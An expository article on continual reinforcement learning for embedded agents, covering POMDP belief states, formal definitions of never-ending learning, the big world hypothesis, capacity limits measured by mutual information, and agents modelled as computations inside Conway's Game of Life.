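# Continual adaptation of agents embedded in their environments

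## Agents, environments and learning without an end point

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its environment and acts on it. Most theories treat the agent and its environment as two separate things with a channel between them. An embedded agent is instead part of its environment and is run by the environment's dynamics, just as the physical laws that govern a building also run the circuits of a robot inside it. What the agent can store, compute and predict therefore depends on its environment, and its actions change the environment it must keep adapting to. Researchers have tried to express these constraints mathematically, and some argue that an embedded agent should never stop learning. Their argument uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a field that developed around agents that are separate from their environments.

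### The loop of observation, action and reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by interacting with an environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number that measures success. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps from now given weight γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

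*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces its subject with the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot moves from one hallway intersection to the next, but sometimes it stays put when it should move, or turns too far. Its sensors sometimes register a T-junction as an L-junction. Suppose the robot delivers parcels and earns a reward of 1 for each.

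If the sensors always revealed exactly where the robot was, it would face a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. For finite MDPs with discounted reward and no final step, there is always a fixed policy, a table from states to actions, that does best from every starting state, so a learner that finds it can stop learning. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the agent never has a reason to change strategy because it always expects to have the same amount of time left.

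Corridors that look alike complicate matters. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to the MDP a set of observations and a function O, which gives the probability of each observation after a given action and arrival in a given state. A robot that responded only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor with the same appearance, so it needs a memory. In the POMDP the memory takes the form of a belief state b, a probability for every state the world might be in. After action a and observation o, the robot computes its new probability for each state s′ as

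b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b).

The sum uses the old probabilities to compute how likely each state is after the action, the factor O gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the results add up to one.

In a small example, a robot moves along a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and if the robot runs into an end wall it stays where it is. The robot starts by assigning probability one third to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for the four cells become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot has received the same observation twice, but it now has good grounds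 to turn back west because it is probably in cell 4. These probabilities are its belief state, which sums up the past so well that no further record of old actions and observations would help it.

That last result assumes a complete and correct model of the building. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) assume much less. They define a history as a sequence of actions and observations. An environment is any function e that takes a history and a next action and returns probabilities for the next observation, and an agent is any function λ that takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action. MDPs and POMDPs are special cases.

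A robot's history grows with every step, and no robot can keep all of it. Its agent state is everything it retains from one step to the next, from a note about a closed door to the weights of a neural network. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), the agent's actions depend on the history only through this state, and an update function produces the next agent state as experience comes in. The agent state could be the belief state or a log of the last ten observations, which takes much less memory and computation to maintain.

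### What the standard picture takes for granted

This picture usually assumes that the agent stands outside its environment, that a designer can in principle make the agent larger than the environment, and that the agent aims at a fixed best policy. Researchers have begun to question all three assumptions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to treating learning as the search for a solution rather than as adaptation. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe the habit of training an agent until it yields a finished product, such as a policy, and then testing that product. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the industrial version of this practice "train-then-fix" and count AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, among its successes.

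Now put the robot's computer, battery and memory where they really are, in the building.

In the equations, the agent computes between steps without using any resources, and the environment affects it only through its observations. A real robot computes on the same battery that turns its wheels, so a long calculation can strand it in a corridor. Water from a leaking pipe can also corrupt its memory directly, rather than through its sensors. A designer can fix part of this mismatch by including battery charge in the POMDP's state. But the policy is still stored on a chip that the water can reach, and the formalism cannot represent the environment directly changing the policy.

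Some of the difficulty in separating an agent from its environment is only a matter of description. Engineers often draw the boundary close to the controller, so that motors and cameras count as environment. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a step that pre-processes the observations and can be assigned to either side. The choice generally changes the optimal value function, yet many existing algorithms behave identically under both descriptions. Redrawing the boundary also doesn't change how the environment physically affects the agent.

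Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, observe that a typical reinforcement learning environment has bounded capacity while the agent can always grow, so nothing constrains the agent in principle. For example, an agent in a simulated corridor can be given more memory by upgrading the workstation. In a real building, any added memory becomes part of the building, so a complete record of the building would have to include the memory that stores it. The agent therefore cannot hold a complete copy, but it can hold a useful summary, such as a floor plan. How much the missing detail matters depends on the task. The big world hypothesis claims that for many learning problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which must then rely on approximate solutions.

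The guarantee that an MDP has a fixed best policy assumes that the function T stays the same. For the robot, T changes as its wheels wear down, tenants move the furniture, and people change their routes to avoid it. Bowling and Elelimy point out that nobody can reset the real world or return it to an earlier state, which rules out the usual way of scoring a policy, by its average over many repeated runs.

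But this assumption holds in some cases. Behdin and colleagues themselves give the example of a checkers program that has provably solved the game. Further learning cannot improve its win rate, even though it runs on a physical machine. A robot that serves one short, unchanging corridor might also gain nothing from further learning. Endless learning is therefore worthwhile for an embedded agent only when the task requires more than the agent can represent, or more than it can find with the time, data and computing power it has.

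### Embedded agency

The best-known general account of agents inside their worlds is *Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, is made of the same material, and can change her own workings for better or worse.

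They call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the formal model of such an agent. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to those that short programs can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

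No comparable theory exists for Emmy, and Demski and Garrabrant sort what is missing into four problem areas:

- **Decision theory** asks what it means to choose the best action when the choice is one more fact about the environment, and not an input to it from outside.
- **Embedded world-models** concerns how an agent can model a world that is too big to fit inside it and that includes the agent itself.
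- **Robust delegation** is the problem of building, or growing into, a more intelligent successor that still serves the original goals.
- **Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts, including optimising processes it has set going by accident, from working against the whole.

The informal survey treats these as views of a single problem. It leaves open how to tell whether an agent like Emmy has stopped learning, and whether she should ever stop.

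### A definition of learning that never stops

The 2023 definition by Abel and colleagues addresses the first of those points. Informally, a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. The definition depends mainly on what "stop" means.

Begin with a set B of behaviours, which they call a basis. Each member of B is a complete rule from histories to action probabilities. A learning rule σ selects a member of B for every history h, and the agent then acts as that member would:

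λ(h) = σ(h)(h).

For the robot, B might contain every possible setting of the weights in a neural network of a certain shape, and σ might be the training procedure that moves from one setting to another. The robot has stopped learning, relative to B, if some history h can occur after which its behaviour always matches that of a single member b of B, so that λ(hh′) = b(hh′) for every continuation h′ that can occur. If no such h and b exist, the robot is a continual learning agent. The definition of continual reinforcement learning also uses a performance measure v and a set Λ of agents that the designer could build by switching among members of B. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if every agent in Λ with the highest v is a continual learning agent relative to B.

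An agent fails this condition if its behaviour settles after even one possible history. The condition concerns only behaviour, so a robot that rewrites its weights every night but never acts differently has stopped learning in this sense. The condition also implies that no member of B can be optimal by itself.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with ten grid worlds that share the same positions and moves but differ in their walls and rewards. The active world changes with probability 0.001 at each step, and the agent sees its position but not which world is active. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each position and updates those estimates from new experience. One version used a constant step size of 0.1. The other shrank its step size to zero, so its estimates eventually stopped changing. Averaged over 250 runs,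 the version that kept learning earned more reward. The researchers call the conclusion unsurprising. They had designed an environment in which any fixed set of estimates goes out of date, so the experiment illustrates the definition but gives no evidence about how common such environments are.

### Memory and learned parameters

A robot can change in response to experience in two ways that engineers normally keep separate. It can update a memory, such as a note that the lift is out of order or a belief about which floor it is on, or it can update learned parameters, such as the network weights that determine how it uses such notes. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* divides the agent state along these lines into a situational state (a summary of current circumstances), an epistemic state (knowledge of the environment) and an algorithmic state (working data that represent nothing outside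 the agent). *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) finds the same division in popular designs such as DQN and MuZero, but uses "aleatoric" instead of "situational".

Bowling and Elelimy formalize the distinction between remembering and learning. Their agent has a fixed function S that reduces any history h to a state S(h), a policy that maps these states to actions, and a learning rule that selects the policy. They define learning as what the learning rule does. On this account, the POMDP robot is remembering, not learning, because it updates its belief state at every step while its policy stays the same.

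Whether an agent counts as a continual learner, though, depends on the choice of B. Suppose the robot in the rearranged building bumps into a few partitions, works out which of the ten layouts it is in, and takes the right routes until the next change. If B contains only rules without memory, which map the current position straight to an action, the robot keeps switching from one member of B to another after every rearrangement and is a continual learner. If B is a larger set containing networks with fixed weights and an internal memory that can track the layout, the robot's entire behaviour may be a single member of B, in which case it has learned nothing since installation. Its circuits and movements are the same in both descriptions. Abel and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Outside one special case, every continual learning problem has an alternative basis that generates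 the same agents but under which the problem is no longer continual.

The agent's behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. As *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) notes, describing an agent as a function of its history ignores the mechanisms that produce its behaviour.

Abel and colleagues themselves raise the objection that this makes the definition empty, and they give two replies. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning must depend on an arbitrarily chosen reference object. They also argue that in practice the choice is constrained, because designers can build only networks of a certain size and use only certain training procedures. The practical reply works well for a particular robot with a particular chip. It gives less support to the general claim that agents should never stop learning, which can be true or false only once somebody has specified which changes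 count as learning. A robot with fixed weights and enough memory might cope with all ten layouts, but with a smaller memory, or ten thousand layouts, it might have to change its weights as well.

In their basic model, Lewandowski and colleagues give an agent a single internal state, which can be read as either memory or parameters, and a single function that updates it. The size of that state limits everything the agent can do.

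## Why an agent smaller than its world should keep learning

Whether an agent needs to keep learning depends on how its capacity compares with the demands of its task. According to the big world hypothesis, the demands usually exceed the capacity. Economists have a version of the same question. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) starts from the view of Leonard Savage, who laid the foundations of Bayesian decision theory, that the theory does not apply in big worlds, where the environment is complex. Leung calls a learning problem a small world if it has far fewer possible states than the learner's memory can hold, and a big world otherwise. In small worlds, the best learner with a bounded memory is almost Bayesian. In big worlds it behaves very differently, and apparent mistakes, such as ignoring correlations or staying overconfident, can be optimal.

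### The argument from a big world

*The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (Javed and Sutton, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to reinforcement learning. The world contains far more than an agent can sense or remember. The agent therefore cannot represent the right action for every situation it may meet, and has to approximate by treating some different situations as the same. The best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing, so the agent should use its capacity for its present circumstances and revise the approximation when they change. This is called tracking. For example, a delivery robot on the third floor of a building should keep a detailed picture of that floor, then overwrite much of it after taking the lift to another.

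*AI Seminar Series 2023* (Amii, 2023) summarises an earlier talk in which Javed said that, for many problems, the agent cannot represent the optimal policy even with infinite data. He also argued that algorithms that work well when an agent has more parameters than it needs can fail when it doesn't.

Javed and Sutton expect agents to remain smaller than their worlds even as computing power grows, because the same growth makes the world more complex. Better hardware lets sensors deliver more data for the agent to process, and it makes the other machines and agents harder to predict. A robot with ten times the memory gains little if it shares the corridors with robots that are ten times as complicated. This is a good argument about markets or traffic, where the other participants also have computers. It is weaker for tasks without such participants, because a building's layout doesn't become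 more complex as computers improve.

Being smaller than its world is also not enough to show that an agent should keep learning. Every embedded agent is smaller than its world, as Demski and Garrabrant note of Emmy, their example of one. *"RL in Big Worlds" Workshop @RLC2026* (Vincent, 2026) defines a big world as an environment more complex than the learning agent. A thermostat is much simpler than the house it heats, but it doesn't need to learn because it can store everything its task requires.

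### The case for simple solutions

The opposing view starts from that gap in the argument. A problem may have a simple solution even in a complicated world, and an overparameterised agent, one with many more adjustable parameters than the solution needs, can find and keep that solution. For example, children learn long division on small numbers and then apply the same short procedure to numbers of any length. On this view, the way to deal with a big world is to build a large agent, train it on varied data until it has found the regularities, and then stop, because further updates would waste computation and might damage a solution that works.

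An agent with many spare parameters can often do well on data it wasn't trained on, even though it has the capacity to memorise its training data. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* proposes that this is because simple functions are more probable than complex ones before training, instead of all models being equally probable. A trained model will then probably extrapolate well, without swinging wildly between the data points. The paper also argues that this bias is nearly unavoidable in typical overparameterised models.

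Simplicity bias helps only where a simple function is also a good one. The two views therefore differ on how large the good solutions are in the problems people care about, which neither the big world argument nor the theory of simplicity bias measures. Single examples cannot settle this, because Javed and Sutton's claim is about many problems, not all.

### Tracking in a world whose rules stay the same

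*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking, in which a learner keeps adjusting instead of converging, can help even when the environment's rules never change. In the paper's simplest example, an agent wanders back and forth between a black region and a white one, and uses a single learned weight to predict which colour it will see. The regions never move, but a learner that keeps adjusting the weight does better than any learner that converges. The paper also shows this advantage in computer Go, where a program can adapt its evaluation to the positions that come up in the current game.

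In a simple example, a sequence alternates forever between 100 ones and 100 zeros. The learner stores one number, p, and predicts at each step that the next observation will equal p. The best fixed value of p is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time and so has a mean squared error of 0.25.

Now suppose the learner moves p halfway towards each observation x after predicting it:

p ← p + ½(x − p).

By the end of a run of ones, p is almost exactly 1, so the first zero produces a squared error of 1. The next two predictions are ½ and ¼, with squared errors of ¼ and 1/16. The errors in the run add up to 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3, which averages about 0.013 over 100 steps, roughly a nineteenth of the best fixed error. A learner that let its step size shrink until p was the average of everything it had seen would return to 0.5.

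Tracking works here because the last few observations are good predictors of the next one. With fair coin flips, half the observations would still be ones, but p would follow random variation and the error would rise to about 0.33. The table gives the mean squared error of four predictors on the original sequence, on a version in which each observation has a 10% chance of being inverted, and on coin flips.

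| Predictor | Alternating runs | Alternating runs with 10% errors | Fair coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moves halfway to each observation | 0.013 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Repeats the last observation | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Counts to 200, with the best fixed prediction for each half of the cycle | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The predictor in the last row has a counter that runs from 1 to 200 and then restarts. On the original sequence, it predicts 1 for the first hundred steps of each cycle and 0 for the rest, and it is never wrong. Its count changes at every step, but in the same way whatever the predictor observes, so there is nothing left to learn. The single-number learner must keep adapting forever on the same sequence, so whether an agent needs to adapt depends on its capacity.

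Counting stored numbers is a poor way to measure capacity. The counter in this example takes only eight bits, fewer than a computer normally uses to store a number like p. A learner that moves p halfway to each observation is in effect storing its past in p, because the binary digits after the point are the past observations, latest first. With unlimited precision, p would contain the whole history. The learner does badly because it has to use p directly as its prediction and cannot look up the observations p contains.

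### A limit on computation and a limit on information

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the goal and treat capacity as a constraint on it. Their agent should earn as much reward per step as it can over an endless lifetime, within a limit on the computation it performs at each step. For a policy π, the average reward is

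r̄(π) = lim inf E[(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T) ÷ T] as T → ∞.

If the running average never settles, the lim inf gives the lowest level to which it keeps returning. The researchers don't specify which resource is limited, because the scarce one may be processor time, memory or communication between processors, depending on the technology. For most of their analysis they assume a single processor that performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations per step. A limit on computation also limits the information the agent can use, because it cannot reread its whole history at each step.

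Researchers often test continual learners on past tasks and treat any loss of performance as a failure. Under average reward, however, forgetting something does no harm if it will never matter again, and little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and picks it up again for a year-long project. A weakness of this objective is that it averages over infinite time, so no finite stretch affects the result. An agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps gets the same score as an otherwise identical agent that doesn't.

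The monograph's version of the counter example is an agent that forecasts electricity prices in a market with two seasons, each with a fixed pattern. A large network that takes the season as an input learns both patterns, and its parameters converge. A small network with room for only one pattern has to relearn the current season's pattern every time the season changes. Its regret, meaning its shortfall against an agent that knew the patterns from the start, therefore never disappears, even though the two patterns stay the same.

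Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn the limit on information into a formula. They simplify the problem to prediction, so the agent observes but does not act. Let Xₜ be the observation at step t, Hₜ the history up to that point, and Uₜ the agent state. An agent has capacity c if

I(Hₜ; Uₜ) ≤ c for every t.

The mutual information I(A; B) is how much knowing A or B reduces uncertainty about the other. The relevant quantity is how much information the agent state carries about the past, regardless of how many numbers the state contains. If the alternating sequence starts at a random point in its cycle, a counter that matches the sequence's position in the cycle carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits of information about the history.

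The agent's error, L(π), compares two predictions of the next observation, one made from the full history and one made from the agent state alone. It is the long-run average of the KL divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The 2023 monograph had split an agent's error into a part due to forgetting and a part due to a failure to take in new information, which its authors call implasticity. The 2024 paper refines this into

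L(π) = lim sup (1/T) × [ Σ I(Uₜ; Xₜ₊₂, …, X_T | Uₜ₊₁, Xₜ₊₁) + Σ I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊₁, …, X_T | Uₜ) ].

The vertical bar means "given". The first sum is forgetting, the information about the future that was in the old agent state but is in neither the new state nor the new observation. The second sum is implasticity, the information about the future that an observation contained but the agent did not put into its state.

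Suppose the delivery robot finds a fire door that will stay shut all week. Its performance suffers from implasticity if it doesn't record the door, and from forgetting if it erases the lift's timetable to make room for the record. Erasing the spot where a visitor once left an umbrella does no harm, because that fact doesn't help the robot predict the future.

The formula assumes the agent makes the best prediction that anyone could derive from the agent state with full knowledge of the environment's probabilities, and it ignores the computation this would take. A real agent has to learn how to use what it remembers, so its error would normally be higher.

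### Two requirements for a simulated big world

The 2024 paper uses these definitions to specify what a test environment needs to stand in for a big world, and argues that existing tests fall short. In Permuted MNIST, for example, a network classifies images of handwritten digits whose pixels have been scrambled, and the scrambling changes abruptly from one task to the next. Once an agent is large enough for tests like this, making it even larger improves its performance very little.

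Their first requirement is that extra capacity should always bring a substantial improvement. Let L(c) be the lowest error that any agent of capacity c can achieve. An environment is k-complex, for some k greater than zero, if

L(c) = Θ(1/cᵏ),

which means that for large c the error stays between two constant multiples of 1/cᵏ. If k is 1, an agent with ten times the capacity can get the error down to about a tenth, however large it was to begin with. The researchers took the idea from large language models, whose error falls as a power of the computing power used. In many classical statistical problems the error falls exponentially instead, so a moderately large agent has almost nothing left to gain. They describe their requirement as "no diminishing returns", but this is true only in proportional terms. If L(c) is exactly 1/c, going from capacity 1 to 10 removes 0.9 of error and going from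 10 to 100 removes 0.09.

The other requirement is that the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning:

lim sup I(Xₜ₊₁; Uₜ₊₁ | Uₜ) > 0 as t → ∞.

In words, observations must keep changing the agent state in ways that the previous state did not already determine. By this criterion, the 200-step counter is not learning, even on the noisy sequence, because its next count never depends on its observations. The POMDP robot is learning for as long as new observations keep changing its belief state, although Bowling and Elelimy would say that it is only remembering. The criterion applies to the whole agent state and does not distinguish memory from learned parameters.

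Kumar and colleagues support the second requirement with a definition of non-stationarity that is relative to the agent. An environment is non-stationary for an agent if

lim sup I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ₊₂, Xₜ₊₃, … | Uₜ) > 0 as t → ∞,

so that each new observation can still bring news about the future that the agent state lacks. Permuted MNIST is non-stationary even for an agent that remembers everything, because nothing in the past reveals the next scrambling. The researchers prefer environments in which an agent with the complete history would eventually run out of news, but every agent with limited capacity would keep receiving it.

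Suppose that an agent in such an environment freezes, meaning it stops updating its state, so that Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ. The new information in the latest observation was missing from the old state, so it is also missing from the new one, which is implasticity by definition. Freezing therefore has a drawback, but this doesn't prove that the agent would do better if it kept learning. An agent whose memory is full can add new information only by discarding old information, and the loss may cancel the gain. For example, suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown bias and an agent can record only ten tosses. The first ten tosses are as informative as the latest ten, so the agent may as well keep the first ten and stop learning.

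The paper acknowledges such exceptions, where the whole history is equally informative and a policy that converges can be optimal. It sets these environments aside on the grounds that they do not reflect reality and do not help in designing continual learners. The need to keep learning therefore does not follow from limited capacity alone. The designer of the simulator has to build it in, and whether real tasks also create this need is still an empirical question.

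One example is Rule 110, a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all update at once. A table with eight entries gives each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. On an infinite row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. It also shows that a simple law does not guarantee a simple solution. The whole law fits into eight bits, but an agent that sees only part of the row cannot use it to work out what is about to arrive from the part it doesn't see.

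Kumar and colleagues showed a neural network 16 cells of a 32-cell ring and had it predict those cells up to 16 steps ahead. For the longer predictions, doubling the network's depth or width roughly halved the error, as expected if k were 1. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The networks covered a narrow range of sizes, and the ring has only about four billion possible states, so a large enough agent would eventually have nothing left to learn from it. Some of the networks also stopped learning when they should have continued, a problem known as loss of plasticity.

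### Are explicit limits arbitrary?

The theory measures capacity as mutual information, but the experiment measured it as depth and width. This illustrates an objection from Lewandowski, who also worked on the simulator paper, and colleagues. They write that explicit limits can be ad hoc, and that limits on information are hard to measure and enforce outside simple mathematical cases. They add that capping capacity makes scaling less effective, although scaling has been a major source of progress in machine learning.

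An easy way to cap the information an agent carries about its past is to limit its memory, because a state stored in b bits cannot carry more than b bits of information. Measuring how much the agent actually retains is much harder. A network with a million 32-bit weights could hold up to 32 million bits about its history, but it may hold far less, and knowing the network's size is not enough to tell how much.

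The objection about scaling is weaker. A computation budget lets researchers compare algorithms fairly at a given size, and they can raise the budget as hardware improves. The larger agent would still have the advantage in a k-complex environment. The 2023 monograph also favours algorithms that improve with more computing power.

The objection that the capacity limit is arbitrary is harder to answer. In a small test environment, a researcher can always make continual learning necessary by setting the limit just below what the task requires. Showing that a network must keep relearning two seasons because it has room for only one shows little if the researcher could have used a network twice the size. Kumar and colleagues can reply that real agents do run out of some resource. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid choosing a limit by placing the agent inside an unbounded environment that also runs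 it, so that however large the agent is, it has less capacity than its environment.

### When fewer states work better

L(c) cannot rise as c grows, because an agent with more capacity can leave some of it unused. But L(c) describes the best possible agent. A real agent has to find a good solution from limited experience, and having fewer internal states can help it do so.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) illustrates this with the children's game of hot and cold. An agent looks for a goal on an infinite grid. It cannot see its position, only whether it is getting closer to the goal (warm) or farther away (cold). With four possible moves and two signals, there are up to 8ᵗ histories of t moves, which is more than a billion after ten moves. Yet the agent can find the goal in near-optimal time if it sorts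 these histories into eight classes, one for each direction of travel. The agent starts within three steps of the goal in training and is tested from farther away. If it has learned the eight classes, it can handle both, because the classes do not depend on distance.

The general analysis begins with an agent that has no such classes. Suppose it acts almost optimally after every history it met in training and arbitrarily after all the others. Its shortfall in discounted reward is then at most

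[d_obs × ε × (R_max + γV_max/2) + d_unk × V_max] ÷ (1 − γ).

Here d_obs and d_unk are the shares of discounted time that the agent spends in familiar and unfamiliar histories, and ε bounds how far its choices in familiar histories are from optimal. R_max and V_max are the largest possible reward and the largest possible long-run value. If ε is small, nearly all the possible loss comes from unfamiliar histories. Finite training cannot cover an infinite set of histories, but it can cover a finite set of classes of histories, which Mustakim and Lehnert call abstract states.

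Their main theorem bounds the agent's loss on test tasks that may start from places it never encountered in training. The bound has one part for approximation error and another for estimation error, and the researchers use it to show how using fewer abstract states can improve test performance. They conclude that an agent probably needs a small, finite set of abstract states to generalise to more complex tasks.

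So more capacity is not always the remedy, at least if capacity means the number of situations an agent can tell apart. The mathematical result assumes that the agent already has a suitable way of sorting histories. An agent that had to discover the eight directions itself might need a large network, which would fit the opposing view that a big learner finds a small solution and keeps it. The grid is an infinite world in which a finite agent can stop learning, but it is unusually convenient because every part of it works the same way. In a building where each floor has its own layout and timetable, a robot that sorted its experience into eight classes would group together places that need different routes. It would have to choose between using more states and relearning repeatedly.

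## Representing an agent as a computation inside its environment

To avoid setting a capacity limit by hand, Lewandowski and colleagues describe the environment as one unbounded computation and the agent as a finite part of it. Their example is the Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970. Like Rule 110, it is a cellular automaton, but its cells form an infinite square grid. Each cell is either live or dead, and all cells update together. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The starting pattern and this rule determine everything that follows.

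The researchers use Life only to prove that suitable environments exist and don't suggest programming an agent in it. But its rule is short enough that a reader can check each of their definitions by hand.

### The environment as one computation

The representation begins with an algorithmic Markov process, which has a set of positions Ξ, a set of states Ω and a transition function T. A state assigns each position a symbol from a finite set that includes a blank, and only finitely many positions may be non-blank. The function T maps each state to the next and must be computable in time polynomial in the number of non-blank positions.

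In Life, the positions are the squares of the grid, "dead" is the blank symbol, and a state is any pattern with finitely many live cells. A dead cell comes to life only if it has live neighbours, so to update a pattern of n live cells, a computer has to check only those cells and their neighbours, which is at most 9n cells. The new pattern therefore also has finitely many live cells.

Proposition 1 shows that every Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can be written as an algorithmic Markov process. A Turing machine has a head that moves along an unbounded tape, reading and writing one letter at a time according to a finite table of instructions. In the proof, each tape position holds a letter, and the position under the head also holds the machine's control state. The function T finds the head, looks up the instruction, writes the new letter and moves the head one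 place. This changes at most two positions, so a finite tape stays finite.

Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program, so some algorithmic Markov processes are universal too. Conway's Game of Life is one, because suitable patterns of cells can act as a universal Turing machine. *Conway's game "Life" perturbed* (2025) notes that Life can also simulate itself on a larger scale.

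### A region and its boundary

Placing an agent inside this computation requires a way to separate a finite part of it from the rest. A region is any finite set of cells, and its boundary is the set of other cells whose present values are needed to compute the region's future. In Life, the boundary for computing a single cell's state one step ahead is its eight neighbours.

Predicting a cell two steps ahead requires knowing the whole 5 × 5 block around it, which adds 24 cells to the cell itself, rather than just its eight neighbours. For example, suppose that a cell and all its neighbours are dead, but that two rows above is a row of five live cells, centred on the same column. After one step, the three cells just above our cell come to life, because each of them had three live neighbours. After two steps, our cell comes to life for the same reason. Without the row of five, it would have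 stayed dead.

The boundary grows with the number of steps because its current contents do not determine its contents at the next step. Influence in Life travels at most one cell per step, so the boundary for k steps is a ring k cells wide. For an m × m region, the ring contains (m + 2k)² − m² = 4k(m + k) cells.

| Steps ahead (k) | Boundary of one cell | Boundary of a 100 × 100 region |
|---|---|---|
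| 1 | 8 | 404 |
| 2 | 24 | 816 |
| 10 | 440 | 4,400 |
| 100 | 40,400 | 80,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues call a region together with its boundary and its k-step rule a k-horizon boundaried Markov process. They call an environment uniformly local if every position has a finite one-step boundary and follows the same local rule, apart from a relabelling of the symbols. Life meets this condition because every cell applies the same rule to its eight neighbours. A grid in which a switch could instantly change a lamp at any distance would not. A universal-local environment is an algorithmic Markov process that is both universal and uniformly local. Such an environment can run any agent's program because it is universal, and every finite region in it has a finite boundary because it is local.

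### The embedded automaton

The agent is an embedded automaton, which consists of three regions and two functions. The region X holds its input, Y holds its output, and Θ holds its internal state. At each of its steps the automaton reads the contents x of its input region, and its present internal state θ and x together determine what happens next:

y = π(x; θ) and θ′ = u(x; θ).

The output function π acts as a policy, and the update function u acts as a learning rule. π and u never change, so anything the agent learns must appear as a change in θ. The input may include a reward, but it doesn't have to.

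Proposition 2 states that such an automaton counts as an agent in the usual sense if, for some number of steps k, the k-step boundary of Θ is exactly the input region X. The automaton is then a boundaried Markov process, its environment is a POMDP, and it interacts with that environment just as a policy with a memory does.

The proof mostly matches up definitions. The contents of Θ after k steps depend only on Θ and its boundary, so if the boundary is X, they are a function u of θ and x. The proof treats the output in the same way, taking Θ and X together as the boundary of Y. For the POMDP, the states are the patterns on the entire grid, the observations are the contents of X, the actions are the contents of Y, and T gives the transitions. The observations are partial because the agent sees only X.

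The comparison is imperfect, because an ordinary POMDP specifies what would follow from any action in any state, but here the state includes the agent and so already determines its action. To ask what would have happened after a different action, we have to imagine overwriting the cells in Y, which the rule of Life would never do. The POMDP description therefore leaves unsolved Demski and Garrabrant's decision-theory problem, that an embedded agent's choice is itself a fact about its environment.

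### How restrictive the boundary condition is

To meet the condition in Proposition 2, an agent in Life with a 100 × 100 memory that updates once per step must take its input from all 404 cells of the surrounding ring. A sensor on one side is not enough, because a live cell touching any other side could alter the memory without being part of the input. Choosing the output also requires care. Cells at the edge of the memory have all their neighbours in Θ or X, but cells farther out also respond to cells the agent does not observe.

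Unlike the standard formalism, the new construction can represent water directly changing the delivery robot's policy, because it defines the input to include anything that touches the memory. The drawback is that "observation" becomes very broad, covering damage as well as information, and the update function becomes whatever the laws of the environment do to the chip, whether or not a designer intended it.

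The definition also requires the k-step rule to be correct for every possible state of the grid. If an engineer surrounds the memory with a pattern that blocks stray signals, the cells beyond the pattern still belong to the boundary, because some arrangement of them would break through. A weaker condition would consider only surroundings that actually occur. This would allow small sensors and thick walls, but the agent's boundary would then be reliable only while its surroundings behaved as expected.

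### What a finite memory rules out

According to Proposition 3, the size of the automaton's internal state space limits its capacity, so it cannot produce some input-output sequences. Capacity here means the number of configurations the memory can take, whereas Kumar and colleagues used mutual information.

Suppose the memory consists of ten cells, each live or dead, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations. Isolate the automaton, so that its input never varies. Among any 1,025 consecutive configurations, at least two must be identical. Because the update function is deterministic, whatever followed the earlier one will also follow the later one, and the automaton will repeat the same cycle forever. In general, a closed deterministic system with N configurations starts to repeat itself within N steps, whatever its program. If the updates were random, the system would still return to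 old configurations, but they might be followed by different ones each time.

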